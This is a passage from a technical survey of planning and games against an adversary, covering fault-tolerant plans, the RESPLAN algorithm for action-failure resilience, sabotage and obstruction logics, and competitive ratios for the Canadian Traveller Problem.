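### When the agent can forget the count

The right action may depend on both the current state and the number of faults so far. Domshlak shows that if every action has at least one normal effect, the agent can use a κ-plan that depends on the state alone.

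To see why, suppose a plan prescribes one action in a state after one fault and a different action in the same state after three. The first action must allow for two more future faults than the second, so it is safe after three faults too, and the agent can use it in both cases. Repeating this replacement leaves one action for each state.

The argument fails if every possible effect of some action counts as a fault. In Domshlak's counterexample, the budget is one fault and the agent can choose between two actions in a certain state. The first always counts as a fault but leads on to the goal. The second normally reaches the goal but can fail and leave the agent at a dead end. If no fault has occurred, the agent must take the first action, because the second could still fail. After a fault, the first action would exceed the budget, so the agent must take the second, which can no longer fail.

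Counting faults can also leave the agent worse off if the budget is too low. In another of Domshlak's examples, again with a budget of one, the agent can take a roundabout route or a shortcut. On the roundabout route, the first action may have no effect, and the agent can always recover from a fault in the second. A fault on the shortcut leads to a dead end. Under a plan that counts faults, the agent can start on the roundabout route and switch to the shortcut after one failure, since by assumption nothing else can go wrong. Under a plan that ignores the count, the agent tries the roundabout route again and reaches the goal after any finite number of faults.

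*Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* (Pineda, Lu and colleagues, 2013) handles faults beyond the budget by replanning during execution. The paper reports near-optimal performance, but under a probabilistic model of faults, so the result is not a guarantee against an adversary.

### Finding a branching plan with a classical planner

Domshlak also shows how a classical planner, which can only produce a list of actions, can find a κ-plan. He translates the problem so that the planner goes through the branches one after another.

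In the simplest case, where each action can go wrong in only one way, the translation uses κ + 1 copies of the facts. Copy 0 describes the state after no faults, copy 1 the state after one fault, and so on. When the planner applies a fallible action in copy 0, the normal result appears in copy 0 and the faulty result in copy 1. The planner must then bring copy 1 to the goal before it can continue with copy 0.

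For example, suppose that a robot has one spare tyre and only has to leave its present location. Its move may fail and give it a flat tyre, and the budget is one. The only plan for the translated problem has five steps:

1. Move, in copy 0. The robot has left in copy 0, but in copy 1 it is still there with a flat tyre.
2. Change the tyre, in copy 1.
3. Move, in copy 1.
4. Close copy 1, which has reached the goal.
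5. Close copy 0, which has also reached the goal.

Read as a tree, this tells the robot to move and, if it gets a flat tyre, to change it and move again.

Domshlak tested the translation on 30 random grids with ten spare tyres each, giving every planner ten minutes per problem. The contingent planner Contingent-FF proved that all but one of the grids had no contingent plan. Domshlak then gave Contingent-FF the version with a fault counter and gave Fast Downward the translated version. With a budget of one fault, Fast Downward solved all 30 grids, either by finding a plan or by proving that none existed, and Contingent-FF solved eight. With a budget of four, Fast Downward solved 28 and Contingent-FF solved three.

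### When a failed action cannot be retried

On the four-place map, roads lead from *s* to *a* and *b*, and from each of those to *g*. Suppose the adversary can make one move fail. If the agent may retry, it can still reach *g* by going through *a* and repeating any move that fails, so the adversary can only delay it by one move. If the adversary can make *k* moves fail, the agent arrives after at most *k* + 2 attempts, for any finite *k*.

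If the agent may not retry, it loses. The adversary lets it reach *a* and then makes the move from *a* to *g* fail. No other road leaves *a*, so the agent is stuck. The same happens if it goes through *b*. Its tolerance is zero, although it was one when the adversary had to delete a road before the agent chose its route.

Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues (2023), in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, study the version without retries. They have in mind failures such as a road that an accident has blocked, or a petrol station that turns out to have no fuel when the driver arrives. A failed action leaves the state unchanged, and the agent can't use that action again on the same journey. They define resilience recursively:

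- A goal state is *k*-resilient for every *k*.
- Any other state is 0-resilient if an ordinary plan leads from it to the goal.
- Any other state is *k*-resilient, for *k* of at least 1, if the agent can take some action *a* such that the next state is *k*-resilient if *a* succeeds, and the present state is (*k* − 1)-resilient without *a* if it fails.

The agent's tolerance is the largest *k* for which its starting state is *k*-resilient. A *k-resilient plan* is a list of actions that passes only through *k*-resilient states. The agent follows this plan until an action fails, and a suitable new plan is then guaranteed to exist.

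The agent therefore needs a choice of at least *k* + 1 actions in every *k*-resilient state before the goal, because otherwise the adversary could make them all fail. On the four-place map, *a* and *b* each have only one road out. A second road from *a* to *g* would let the agent tolerate one failure. The agent could head for *a*, where it would have a spare road, and if the move to *a* failed, it could go safely through *b*.

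The version without retries is a special case of fault-tolerant planning. The encoding adds a fact for each action that records whether it has failed, and forbids the action once that fact is true. Each action still has only one normal effect, so Domshlak's PSPACE result applies. The number of possible combinations of failures can still be very large. *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same difficulty in a probabilistic model of robots whose motors and other moving parts can break down. It reduces computation by reusing results between similar combinations. Because use can wear parts out in this model, a plan that allows for breakdowns may have the robot save critical parts for when they are needed.

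### Seven places and two failures

Aineto and colleagues illustrate their definition with a map of seven places, A to G, linked by one-way roads, railways and flights. The agent starts at A and must reach G. From D it can go to G by road, by rail, or through F, so it can still arrive after any two failures there. From F there is only a train to G. They find that A, B and D are 2-resilient, C and E are 1-resilient, and F is 0-resilient.

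The route A–B–F–G works in the nominal model, but one failure at F strands the agent. The route A–B–D–G has the same number of moves and is 2-resilient.

The RESPLAN algorithm finds such routes by calling a classical planner repeatedly. It keeps a list of checks, each testing whether a given state is resilient to a given number of further failures when certain failed actions are no longer available. When the planner finds a plan, RESPLAN starts at the end of the plan and adds two checks for each state, one for whether the state has the required resilience and one for whether the agent could recover there if the planned action failed.

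Suppose the first plan on the seven-place map is A–B–F–G and the budget is two. RESPLAN checks whether the agent could recover at F if the train from there failed. The planner finds no other way to G, so F is not 2-resilient, and RESPLAN rules out plans that pass through F while two failures are still possible. The planner then finds a route from B by road through D. If the road from D to G fails, the agent can take the train from D, and if that fails too, it can go through F, because the adversary has no failures left. D is therefore 2-resilient, and similar checks at B and A complete the proof.

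Jensen and colleagues warned against assuming that a few calls to a classical planner would be enough. Checking a given plan against single faults takes only one call for each fault that could occur along it, but a planner may have to discard many plans before it finds one that passes. RESPLAN reduces this work by recording which states have failed the test. If a state can't survive one failure without a certain action, it can't survive two with that action available, since that action might be the first to fail.

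### How well RESPLAN works

Aineto and colleagues compared RESPLAN with two FOND planners, MyND and FOND-SAT, which received a translated version of each problem. They used 136 problems, 106 from planning competitions and 30 they built themselves with enough spare vehicles and equipment to allow high resilience. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many resilient plans each one found, and how often RESPLAN and MyND proved that there was none, which FOND-SAT cannot do.

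| Budget | Plans: RESPLAN | Plans: MyND | Plans: FOND-SAT | No plan: RESPLAN | No plan: MyND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 19 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 41 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 15 |

RESPLAN was far better than the other planners at finding plans. With a budget of one failure, it found most of its plans in under ten seconds. No planner found a plan for the competition problems that could survive more than two failures, so all the plans for budgets of three and four were for the 30 purpose-built problems.

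The table also shows that RESPLAN reached no answer for 44 of the 136 problems with a budget of one, and for 118 with a budget of four. A timeout doesn't show whether the agent has a winning strategy.

MyND was somewhat better at proving that no plan exists. Aineto and colleagues think this is because RESPLAN works from the end of a plan and can spend most of its time proving that the last part is resilient before finding that an earlier part is not. Rovetta (2025), in a doctoral paper also called *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, proposes using *landmarks*, conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point, to detect problems with no resilient plan early. For example, if every plan has to use one of three particular actions, three failures can stop the agent, so it can tolerate at most two. Rovetta, Aineto and colleagues have since built landmarks into a new version of RESPLAN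 and report substantial gains, especially on such problems.

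## What if the adversary removes routes while the agent is moving?

Unlike an adversary who makes actions fail, the adversary in a *sabotage game* can permanently delete any road on the map, including one the agent would not reach for many moves. *An Essay on Sabotage and Obstruction* (van Benthem, 2005) used the game to study how much harder a computing task becomes when an opponent tries to stop it from being completed. One of its examples was route finding, which is easy without an opponent.

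Each round, the agent moves along one road out of its current place, and the adversary then deletes one road anywhere on the map. The agent wins if it reaches the goal and loses if it gets stuck at a place with no road out. Both players see everything. The agent moves first here, as in *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026), though some versions let the adversary go first.

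On many maps, an adversary who deletes one road per turn can always stop the agent. Suppose there is only one goal and never more than one road from one place to another. Whenever the agent arrives next to the goal, the adversary deletes the road between them, so an agent that doesn't start next to the goal can never reach it. The agent has a chance only if some place offers two ways to finish, such as parallel roads to the goal or roads to two different goals. Löding and Rohde (2003) allow parallel roads in *Solving the Sabotage Game is PSPACE-hard*.

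### Waiting for the agent to commit itself

In the original game, only the size of the map limits the number of deletions. An adversary with a budget of *k* may delete at most *k* roads in the whole game, still no more than one per turn. It may pass on any turn.

On the four-place map, roads lead from *s* to *a* and *b*, and from each of those to *g*. An agent that sees the damage before it starts can reach *g* despite any single deletion. But an adversary with one deletion can win by waiting until the agent reaches *a* or *b*, then deleting the road from there to *g*. The agent's tolerance therefore falls from one deletion to zero.

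Adding a road from *a* to *b* lets the agent win again, provided it goes to *a* first. If the adversary then deletes the road from *a* to *g*, the agent can still reach *g* through *b*, because the adversary has no deletions left. If the adversary deletes any other road, the agent goes straight to *g*. The agent would still lose if it went to *b* first, because *b* has only one road out.

The minimum cut is two with or without the new road, so the road is useless against an adversary who acts in advance, and a designer who only counted separate routes would see no reason to build it. It helps when the adversary acts while the agent is moving, because it gives the agent another way to go after committing to *a*.

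### Why polynomial memory is enough

Each round of the original game removes a road, so play on a map with *m* roads lasts at most *m* rounds. A program can decide who wins by trying every line of play. It follows one line to the end, backs up to the last choice and tries the next alternative, so it only has to store the current line. With 100 roads, that is at most about 200 positions of a little over 100 bits each, or roughly three kilobytes. A table of all positions would need entries for 2¹⁰⁰ sets of remaining roads. The search uses polynomial memory, so deciding who wins is in PSPACE.

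The same is true if the adversary has a budget and may pass, even when the budget is part of the input. While the adversary passes, an agent that always moves to a position of lower rank never visits the same place twice. If the agent can win, this strategy therefore wins within *n*(*k* + 1) moves, where *n* is the number of places and *k* is the budget.

Van Benthem obtained the PSPACE bound by translating the game into the question of whether a logical formula is true of a given map. *Sabotage modal logic* has a compact notation for such formulas. In this logic, ◇φ means that some road leads from the present place to one where φ holds, and ■φ means that φ holds at the present place whichever road the adversary deletes. If *g* marks the goal, Gierasimczuk and Thoft express the existence of a winning strategy as follows (with different letters):

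W₀ = *g*

Wᵢ₊₁ = *g* ∨ ◇■Wᵢ

The second line means that the agent is already at the goal or can make a move after which Wᵢ holds no matter what the adversary deletes. On a map with *m* roads, the agent has a winning strategy exactly when Wₘ is true at the start. On the four-place map, W₁ is true at *a* as long as the road to *g* is open, but W₂ is false at *s* because deleting that road makes W₁ false at *a*, and the same is true at *b*.

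The symbol ■ makes the logic much harder to work with. Checking an ordinary modal formula on a given map takes polynomial time, as van Benthem notes in *Graph Games and Logic Design, the Case of Sabotage and Edge Cutting* (2025). Aucher, van Benthem and Grossi (2016) report that checking a formula is PSPACE-complete for a version of sabotage modal logic with several kinds of road. Whether any map satisfies a given formula is undecidable, which means that no program can answer correctly in every case.

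### Turning moves into quantifiers

Löding and Rohde proved that the sabotage game is also PSPACE-hard, so it is PSPACE-complete. They proved the same for games in which the agent has to visit every place exactly once or search the whole map.

A hardness proof of this kind turns a formula such as "for every *x* there is a *y* such that exactly one of them is true" into a map on which the players' moves act as the quantifiers. A variable can be represented by a fork with one exit for "true" and one for "false". The agent's free choice of exit acts as "there is", while the adversary acts as "for every" by deleting one exit and forcing the agent through the other.

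A proof must also prevent the adversary from using its turns to delete roads elsewhere. The designer of the map can force many of the adversary's deletions by including places with an open road to the goal, since the adversary must delete that road as soon as the agent arrives. After the last fork, the map has to test the formula. Such proofs commonly let the adversary pick a part of the formula that it claims is false, and let the agent answer with a variable that makes that part true.

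Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann's proof for a related problem, in *On Angels and Demons* (2026), makes it easier to see how deletions set variables. Their map is a star in which each variable has two outer places, one for "true" and one for "false", with roads to and from the centre. Deleting the road from the centre to the "false" place makes the variable true, and deleting the road from the centre to the "true" place makes it false.

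In the example with *x* and *y*, the formula for the star is true only if, for every deletion that settles *x*, some deletion settles *y* the other way. If the road to "*x* false" has been deleted, the right reply is to delete the road to "*y* true". The formula also rules out improper deletions by requiring that, after each deletion, one road remains for each settled variable and both roads remain for each unsettled one. In the sabotage game, the agent's only aim is to reach the goal, so the map has to rule out improper deletions instead.

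### What a small budget saves

When the agent sees every deletion, the attractor method works as long as each position includes the set of deleted roads. With 100 roads and a budget of two deletions, there are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 possible sets. If the map has 50 places and either player may be about to move, there are 505,100 positions, which a computer can work through almost instantly. A budget of ten allows about 1.9 × 10¹³ sets and nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ positions. For any fixed budget, the number of positions is polynomial in the size of the map, so the problem is in P.

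If the budget is part of the input, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is at least as hard as the original game because a budget equal to the number of roads is no restriction, and passing never helps an adversary who could delete a road instead.

The budget matters in a similar way when the adversary penalizes the use of roads instead of deleting them. Raju and colleagues describe earlier work on a game in which the adversary distributes its budget among the roads as penalties, and the agent tries to reach its goal with the smallest total penalty. Deciding whether the agent can keep that total below a threshold is EXPTIME-complete in general but takes polynomial time if the budget is fixed.

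### An adversary who has to travel

An adversary that can delete any road at any time is often unrealistic. Someone laying traps has to travel to each site, and an intruder may have to break into one computer before attacking the next. In Raju and colleagues' version of the game, the adversary has its own starting place and its own network of roads. On each turn it moves along one road and may disable the place at either end, unless the agent is there or the budget has run out. The agent loses if it enters a disabled place.

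The adversary's road network can also represent the time an attack takes. In one example, an intruder can move directly from any of three routers to a fourth, but must return to its starting point before attacking another of the three. Attacking another of the three therefore takes two steps, while attacking the fourth takes one. The game can include several intruders too. With one intruder in the internet provider's network and another in the company's, each has to disable only one router to stop the message, even if the agent sees everything.

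### When the agent cannot see every deletion

Raju and colleagues assume that the agent sees where the adversary goes but may not see what it disables. Every place the adversary has visited is therefore a *suspect*, which the agent must avoid until it has inspected it. In one version the agent can inspect neighboring places, and in another it can't inspect any.

An agent that can inspect neighbouring places has incomplete information, and the usual method of solving such games would take doubly exponential time here. Raju and colleagues avoid this by letting the adversary postpone its decisions. After passing through a place, the adversary doesn't have to choose whether it disabled that place, within its budget, until the agent is close enough to look. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the agent's strategy has to work in both cases.

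The result is an ordinary reachability game whose positions record the suspects and the disabled places found so far. The attractor method solves it in exponential time. No method can do much better in the worst case, since the problem is EXPTIME-complete even if the adversary can disable only one place.

The proof uses the agent's suspicions as computer memory. Each memory cell has two places on the map, one for the value 0 and one for 1, and the cell holds the value whose place the agent suspects. The adversary writes a value by walking through a place, and the agent erases it by inspecting that place. If the adversary lies about a stored value, the agent can escape to the goal through a place it knows to be safe. The two players thus imitate a computation in which each makes some of the choices. Such computations can solve every problem in EXPTIME with polynomial memory.

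An adversary that plays this game well never disables anything, because only the possibility that it might do so hinders the agent. If it did disable a place, the agent would discover the damage on its next inspection, know that the budget was spent, and head for the goal through places it had previously avoided.

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether the agent has a winning strategy when the budget is at least one. Raju and colleagues give the results for fixed and unlimited budgets. The results for a budget given as part of the input follow from their proofs and the bound on the length of play.

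| Disabled places the agent can see | Fixed budget | Budget in the input | Unlimited budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | P | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Those next to it | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| None | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The paper's theorems directly support all but one of the fixed and unlimited entries. The exception is an agent with no sight facing a fixed-budget adversary. Raju and colleagues prove that this problem is in PSPACE, but they prove hardness only for an unlimited budget. Hardness for a fixed budget follows from that result. An agent that can't inspect anything must avoid every place the adversary has visited, because any one of them might be disabled. An agent facing an unlimited budget must do the same, because the adversary may have disabled them all. The agent therefore has a winning strategy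 in both games or in neither.

When the adversary's budget is part of the input and there is full observability, the problem is in PSPACE because an agent that can win can again do so in a polynomial number of moves. Between one disabling and the next, it never needs to repeat a combination of its own location, the adversary's location and whose turn it is. A map with *n* places has at most 2*n*² such combinations, and the adversary can disable places at most *n* times.

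In the middle row, a larger budget makes the problem easier to solve, assuming that PSPACE and EXPTIME differ. When the adversary's budget is unlimited, the agent has to give up on every place the adversary visits, so its options only shrink and the game ends quickly. When the budget is one, the agent can clear suspects by inspecting them, but the adversary can make them suspect again, so the game may last for an exponential number of moves.

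The full-sight game can still provide a quick check for an agent with limited sight, because an adversary that wins when the agent sees everything also wins when it sees less. But an agent that wins with full sight may still lose with limited sight. Raju and colleagues compared the two computations on random networks with an adversary that could disable at most two places. They found the adversary's strategies in the full-sight game in under a second. Computing the strategy of an agent with limited sight took exponentially longer as the network grew, and timed out after ten minutes at 20 places. Designers can therefore learn quickly that a network is unsafe, but proving that it is safe may take much longer.

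### Roads that reopen

In the games so far, deletions are permanent. *Obstruction logic*, which Catta, Leneutre and Malvone introduced in 2023, describes an adversary that closes roads for one turn only. Each road has a numerical weight. Before every move by the agent, the adversary may close some of the roads leading out of the agent's current location, as long as their total weight is at most *n*. All roads reopen after the move. The limit *n* applies to each turn separately, whereas a budget covers the whole game.

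The logic was designed for computer security, where the adversary is usually a defender and the agent an intruder. A defender can block an attack for a while by reconfiguring part of the system, but each reconfiguration interrupts the service.

The adversary must always leave the agent at least one road out of its current place. On the four-place map, *a* and *b* each have only one road out, so the adversary can't stop the agent. Now suppose the agent may also stay where it is, represented by a road from each place back to itself. If the adversary can close at most one road per turn, it can close the road from *a* to *g* every turn and keep the agent at *a* forever.

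Deciding who wins takes polynomial time because the players don't need to remember any closures. A program can work backwards from the goal, adding a place to the agent's winning region when closing all the roads from it into the region would exceed the adversary's budget *n*, or when all its roads lead into the region. The method is similar to the earlier one for an adversary with a separate budget at each place. In the example with staying allowed, *a* joins the region if it has a second road to *g*. If *b* also has a second road to *g*, then *b* and *s* join too, because *s* now has two roads into the region and the adversary can close only one.

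Catta and colleagues define a similar logic, *strategic deconstruction logic*, in which the adversary deletes roads permanently. Its deletions are again limited each turn, but it can make them anywhere on the map. Checking whether a formula holds on a given map is now PSPACE-complete instead of polynomial-time, because the state of the game includes which roads remain.

Permanent deletion lets the adversary prepare far ahead. Suppose the agent must walk along a corridor of ten places. The last place has eleven exits, and only one leads to a trap. If the adversary deletes one road before each move, it can remove all ten safe exits by the time the agent has to choose. In obstruction logic, it would have to close all ten at once, which would take ten times the deletion budget per turn. Catta and colleagues use maps of this kind to prove that obstruction logic cannot express everything that strategic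 deconstruction logic can.

### Clocks and new roads

Several recent papers extend these games to deadlines, chance and repairs. Cortes, Leneutre and colleagues (2025), in *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models*, add clocks to obstruction logic. A road may be open only while a clock shows less than a certain time, and taking a road may reset a clock. A formula can express, for example, that a defender can keep an intruder away from a server for at least ten minutes. Checking such a formula is PSPACE-complete because of the clocks, since checking formulas about timed systems was already PSPACE-complete without an adversary.

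*Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (Leneutre, Malvone and Ortiz, 2025) replaces the clocks with probabilities. Its formulas can express that a defender can keep the chance of a successful attack below a given level. The paper gives a polynomial-time method for checking these formulas, so adding probabilities does not increase the complexity as much as adding clocks does.

Roads can also appear during the game. In *strategic construction logic*, also by Catta and colleagues, a helper called the angel adds roads up to a limit per turn. Checking a formula is PSPACE-complete, as it is for deletion alone. The angel can add a road but can't make the agent take it. In one example, a computer user who has mistyped a password is stuck in an error state. Adding a link back to the login page lets the user try again, but the user may still stay where they are.

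*Strategic update logic* has an adversary and a helper, who act at the same time. In one example, a security engineer deletes links to keep an attacker in the error state from reaching an administrator's module, while an accomplice adds links. The engineer can delete links with a total cost of up to 2 per turn. This is enough if the accomplice's limit is 1 per turn, but not if it is also 2.

The problem may be much harder to analyse when roads can both appear and disappear. If only one kind of change is allowed, the map can change at most once per possible road, but with both, play may pass through an exponential number of maps. Ten places allow 100 one-way roads (counting roads from a place to itself), and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ maps. Catta and colleagues show that exponential memory is enough to check a formula. The only lower bound they give is PSPACE-hardness, so the exact complexity remains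 open. If formulas can refer only to the next step, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

### When both players move at once

Sabotage modal logic requires a different formula for each order of play and can't describe simultaneous moves. Gierasimczuk and Thoft instead use *alternating-time temporal logic*, which can directly express that a player has a strategy for achieving an outcome. In their simultaneous version of the game, the agent and the adversary each choose a road. If they choose the same one, nothing changes. Otherwise the agent moves and the adversary's road disappears.

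Under these rules, neither player may have a winning strategy. Suppose the agent stands at a place with roads to two different goals. For any fixed rule the agent uses to choose between them, some adversary blocks whichever road it chooses on every turn and keeps it there forever. Any fixed rule for the adversary also fails, because some agent takes the other road and wins at once. If the agent tosses a coin to choose and the adversary can't predict the result, the agent has at least an even chance of winning on each turn and will eventually win with probability 1. This is weaker than a guarantee of winning against every possible sequence of choices.

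Gierasimczuk and Thoft also introduce a *liveness* game, in which the agent has no goal and only has to keep moving for a given number of turns. The adversary again deletes one road after each move, with no limit on the total. Starting from *s* on the four-place map, the agent can be sure of only one move. With the extra road from *a* to *b*, it can be sure of two, by going to *a* and then taking whichever road is left. This version suits a system that has to keep running for as long as possible while its connections fail.

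Their logic can also describe what the players know, which matters because an agent may be able to win without knowing how. Suppose two one-way roads lead from a fork to the goal, and the adversary has closed one of them. The agent knows that one is closed but can find out which only by setting off, when it is too late to turn back. The open road would take it to the goal, but it cannot be sure of choosing that road.

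## What if the agent discovers the changes only on reaching them?

An agent that takes a blocked road at a fork fails to reach its goal only if it can't turn back. If it can travel roads in both directions, it can return to the fork and try the other road, so a wrong guess only makes the trip longer. *Shortest paths without a map* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1991) calls this setting the *Canadian Traveller Problem*. The agent has a complete road map, but snow may have blocked some of the roads, and it learns whether a road is blocked only when it reaches one end of it. A malicious adversary chooses which roads the snow blocks.

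An adversary with a budget of *k* blocks at most *k* roads. Each road's condition stays the same throughout the journey, whereas the adversary in a sabotage game with limited sight can keep causing damage. Since the agent can always turn back, it can eventually explore every place it can reach. Bellitto, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* that the agent's tolerance therefore depends only on the number of routes that share no roads, just as if it had seen every closure before it started. Most research on the problem assumes that the goal stays reachable and studies how much farther the agent has to travel.

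### Measuring the cost of not knowing

The usual measure is the *competitive ratio*:

distance the agent travels ÷ length of the shortest route that avoids every blocked road

A strategy guarantees a ratio of *c* if this number never exceeds *c*, whichever roads the adversary blocks within its budget. An agent that travels 30 km when it could have arrived in 12 has a ratio of 2.5. (Research on learning agents more often subtracts the best possible result from the actual one, which gives the *regret*.)

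Minimizing the ratio can require a different route from minimizing the worst-case distance. Suppose that two direct 10 km roads and a 1 km lane lead from the start to the goal, and that the lane may be blocked at its far end. The budget is one. An agent that takes a direct road never travels more than 10 km, but its ratio is 10 if the lane was open. An agent that tries the lane first may have to turn back and travel 12 km in total, but its ratio is never more than 1.2.

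### Why the best guarantee is 2*k* + 1

Westphal proved that no deterministic strategy, meaning one that makes no random choices, can guarantee a ratio below 2*k* + 1 on every map. *The Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted and arbitrarily weighted outerplanar graphs* (Beaudou, Bergé and colleagues, 2024) describes the map he used, which has *k* + 1 identical routes that meet only at the start and the goal. Each route has length 1 and ends with a road of negligible length.

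The adversary blocks the last road of each of the first *k* routes that the agent follows to the far end. The agent discovers each blockage only after walking the whole route, and must then walk back to try another. If each route has length 1, the agent travels 2 for each blocked route and 1 for the open one, for a total of 2*k* + 1. An agent that knew the blockages would travel 1. The adversary can choose the blockages before the journey begins because it can predict what a deterministic agent will do.

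A simple strategy by Westphal achieves this ratio on every map. According to *Canadians Should Travel Randomly*, by Demaine, Huang and colleagues, the agent follows the shortest route with no road it knows to be blocked. Whenever it meets a blockage, it returns to the start and chooses a new route in the same way.

To see why this works, let *d* be the length of the shortest route that avoids every blocked road. The agent always has that route available, so it never sets out on a longer one. A failed attempt therefore costs at most 2*d*, including the way back. Each failure reveals at least one new blocked road, so there are at most *k* failures. The last attempt costs at most *d*, and the total is at most

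2*kd* + *d* = (2*k* + 1)*d*.

With a budget of two and three routes of 10 km each, the agent may walk 10 km out and back twice and then 10 km to the goal. That is 50 km instead of 10, a ratio of 5. If the routes are 10, 12 and 15 km long, the agent does better:

| Routes blocked at the far end | Distance travelled | Shortest open route | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 km | 10 km | 1 |
| 10 km | 20 + 12 = 32 km | 12 km | 2.67 |
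| 10 km and 12 km | 20 + 24 + 15 = 59 km | 15 km | 3.93 |

Routes of equal length are the worst case because each failed attempt is then as long as the successful one. The agent can use this strategy without knowing *k*, although the strategy's guarantee depends on *k*.

### Trying routes in random order

On the map with three 10 km routes, suppose the agent picks the order at random. It is equally likely to find the open route on its first, second or third try, so it travels 10, 30 or 50 km. The average is 30 km, which is 3 times the length of the open route. With *k* + 1 routes, the possible ratios are 1, 3, 5, …, 2*k* + 1, and their average is *k* + 1.

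Westphal showed that no randomised strategy can guarantee an expected ratio below *k* + 1 on every map. If the adversary picks the open route at random, every order of trying the routes has an expected ratio of at least *k* + 1, and so does any random mixture of orders. So for each strategy, at least one choice of open route gives an expected ratio of at least *k* + 1.

*Traveling in Canada* (Bender, 2013) reports a strategy that achieves a ratio of *k* + 1 on every map whose routes meet only at the start and the goal, even if their lengths differ. Shiri and Salman later corrected it, according to a student survey by Alek, Nathan and Ryan. Demaine and colleagues achieve the same ratio on maps where all routes have the same length and may merge on the way to the goal but never separate again.

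For maps in general, Demaine and colleagues give a strategy with an expected ratio of about 1.71*k* + 1, or 4.41 for a budget of two. At each restart, the agent usually takes the shortest route not known to be blocked, but sometimes it tries all the routes up to 41 percent longer than that, in random order. If one of them is open, the agent makes fewer failed attempts on average because the order is random. If all are blocked, the best open route must be more than 41 percent longer than the shortest one the agent tried, so the failed attempts add less to the ratio.

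These expected ratios hold only against an *oblivious* adversary, who must choose the blockages without seeing the agent's random choices. An adversary who saw each choice first would block every route the agent tried until the blockage budget ran out, and the ratio would again be 2*k* + 1. A deterministic agent does no better against an oblivious adversary, because the adversary can predict its choices.

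### Why the agent should be willing to turn back

A driver who meets a blocked road usually takes the shortest way to the goal from there. This *greedy* strategy can do far worse than returning to the start. Demaine and colleagues cite a proof by Xu and colleagues that the greedy strategy's ratio can grow exponentially with *k*.

For example, suppose that an open road of 1 km leads from the start to the goal. A junction just under 1 km away in another direction offers a shortcut of negligible length to the goal, so the greedy agent goes there and finds the shortcut blocked. Going back and taking the open road would now be a 2 km trip, but another shortcut begins just under 2 km farther on, so the agent tries that one. If it is blocked too, the trip back to the goal is nearly 4 km, and the next shortcut is just under 4 km away. If the agent turns back after *k* blocked shortcuts, it travels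 nearly 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 km in total to reach the goal. With ten blocked shortcuts, that is about 2,047 km instead of 1 km.

Xu and colleagues proved that the greedy strategy has a ratio of 3 on rectangular grids if there are few blockages compared with the distance to the goal. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) shows that with more blockages the ratio can grow in proportion to *k*, even though a city-like grid always has another street nearby.

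In their example, every road has length 1, and the goal is three roads to the right of the start in a large square grid. The agent takes the first road and finds that the next one is blocked, as is the road leading down. It goes up one row and finds the parallel road blocked too. The adversary does the same in row after row. Each time, going up another row looks two roads shorter than going back and passing underneath, so the agent keeps climbing until it finds a way across and comes down to the goal. With *k* blockages, it travels 2*k* + 1 roads, while the route underneath takes five. With 100 blockages, it travels 201 roads, about 40 times as many. An agent that returned to the start after each blockage would travel at most 11 roads on this map, however large *k* was.

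### Which guarantees are hard to compute

The bound of 2*k* + 1 is for the worst map. A particular map may allow a much lower ratio, but finding the best strategy for it can be hard. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that deciding whether any strategy guarantees a given competitive ratio is PSPACE-complete when the number of possible blockages has no fixed limit.

As in the sabotage game, their proof turns the quantifiers of a logical formula into moves. When the agent aims for a low ratio, the adversary also gains a new threat. As long as a short route might still be open, the agent can't settle for a long but safe one, because the adversary could then leave the short route open and make the ratio very high.

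In *The Canadian Traveller Problem*, Bar-Noy and Schieber (1991) studied a different quantity, the longest time the journey can take, and gave a strategy that minimizes it. Computing the strategy takes polynomial time if *k* is fixed, but the problem is PSPACE-complete if *k* is part of the input.

Bellitto and colleagues explain that the polynomial-time result applies to a slightly different game, in which the adversary may still block a road after the agent has seen it open. If the condition of each road is fixed, deciding whether the agent can always arrive within a given time is NP-hard even for a budget of four. They conjecture that it is NP-hard even for a budget of two. Nikolova and Karger (2008), in *Route Planning under Uncertainty*, had already remarked that Bar-Noy and Schieber's assumptions change the problem significantly and allow an efficient solution.

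An example by Bellitto and colleagues shows how much the difference matters. The agent has 17 hours to reach the goal, and the adversary can block two roads. At the start, the agent sees that the road to town A is open, but its best first move is to go to town B. If it finds the road from B to the goal blocked, it should return and go through A. Because the road to A is still open, this gets it to the goal in time wherever the other blockage is. If the adversary could have blocked that road in the meantime, the journey might take 18 hours.

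The agent therefore has to remember the open roads it has seen as well as the blocked ones. Even with a small fixed budget, it may have seen any of exponentially many combinations of open roads. In Bar-Noy and Schieber's version, the agent only needs to remember the blocked roads, so a fixed budget keeps the number of combinations polynomial.

### When the agent can never return

Memory of open roads is useless if the agent can never come back to them. Bellitto and colleagues give a fast method for maps with one-way roads and no loops, which takes polynomial time even when *k* is part of the input. Let Dᵢ(*v*) be the longest time the agent may need from place *v* if the adversary can still block *i* roads. At the goal, this is 0. Elsewhere:

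Dᵢ(*v*) = the maximum, over *j* = 0, 1, …, *i*, of the (*j* + 1)th smallest value of [time from *v* to *u*] + Dᵢ₋ⱼ(*u*)

where *u* ranges over the places to which a road leads from *v*. The formula says that the adversary blocks the *j* best roads out of *v*, and the agent takes the next best one against an adversary with *i* − *j* blockages left. If the agent has too few roads to choose from, the time is infinite.

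On the four-place map with the extra road from *a* to *b*, suppose each road takes one hour and the budget is one. D₁(*b*) is infinite, and D₁(*a*) is 2, the time needed to go through *b*. As in the sabotage game, the agent should go to *a* first if it can. D₁(*s*) is 3, so it always arrives within three hours.

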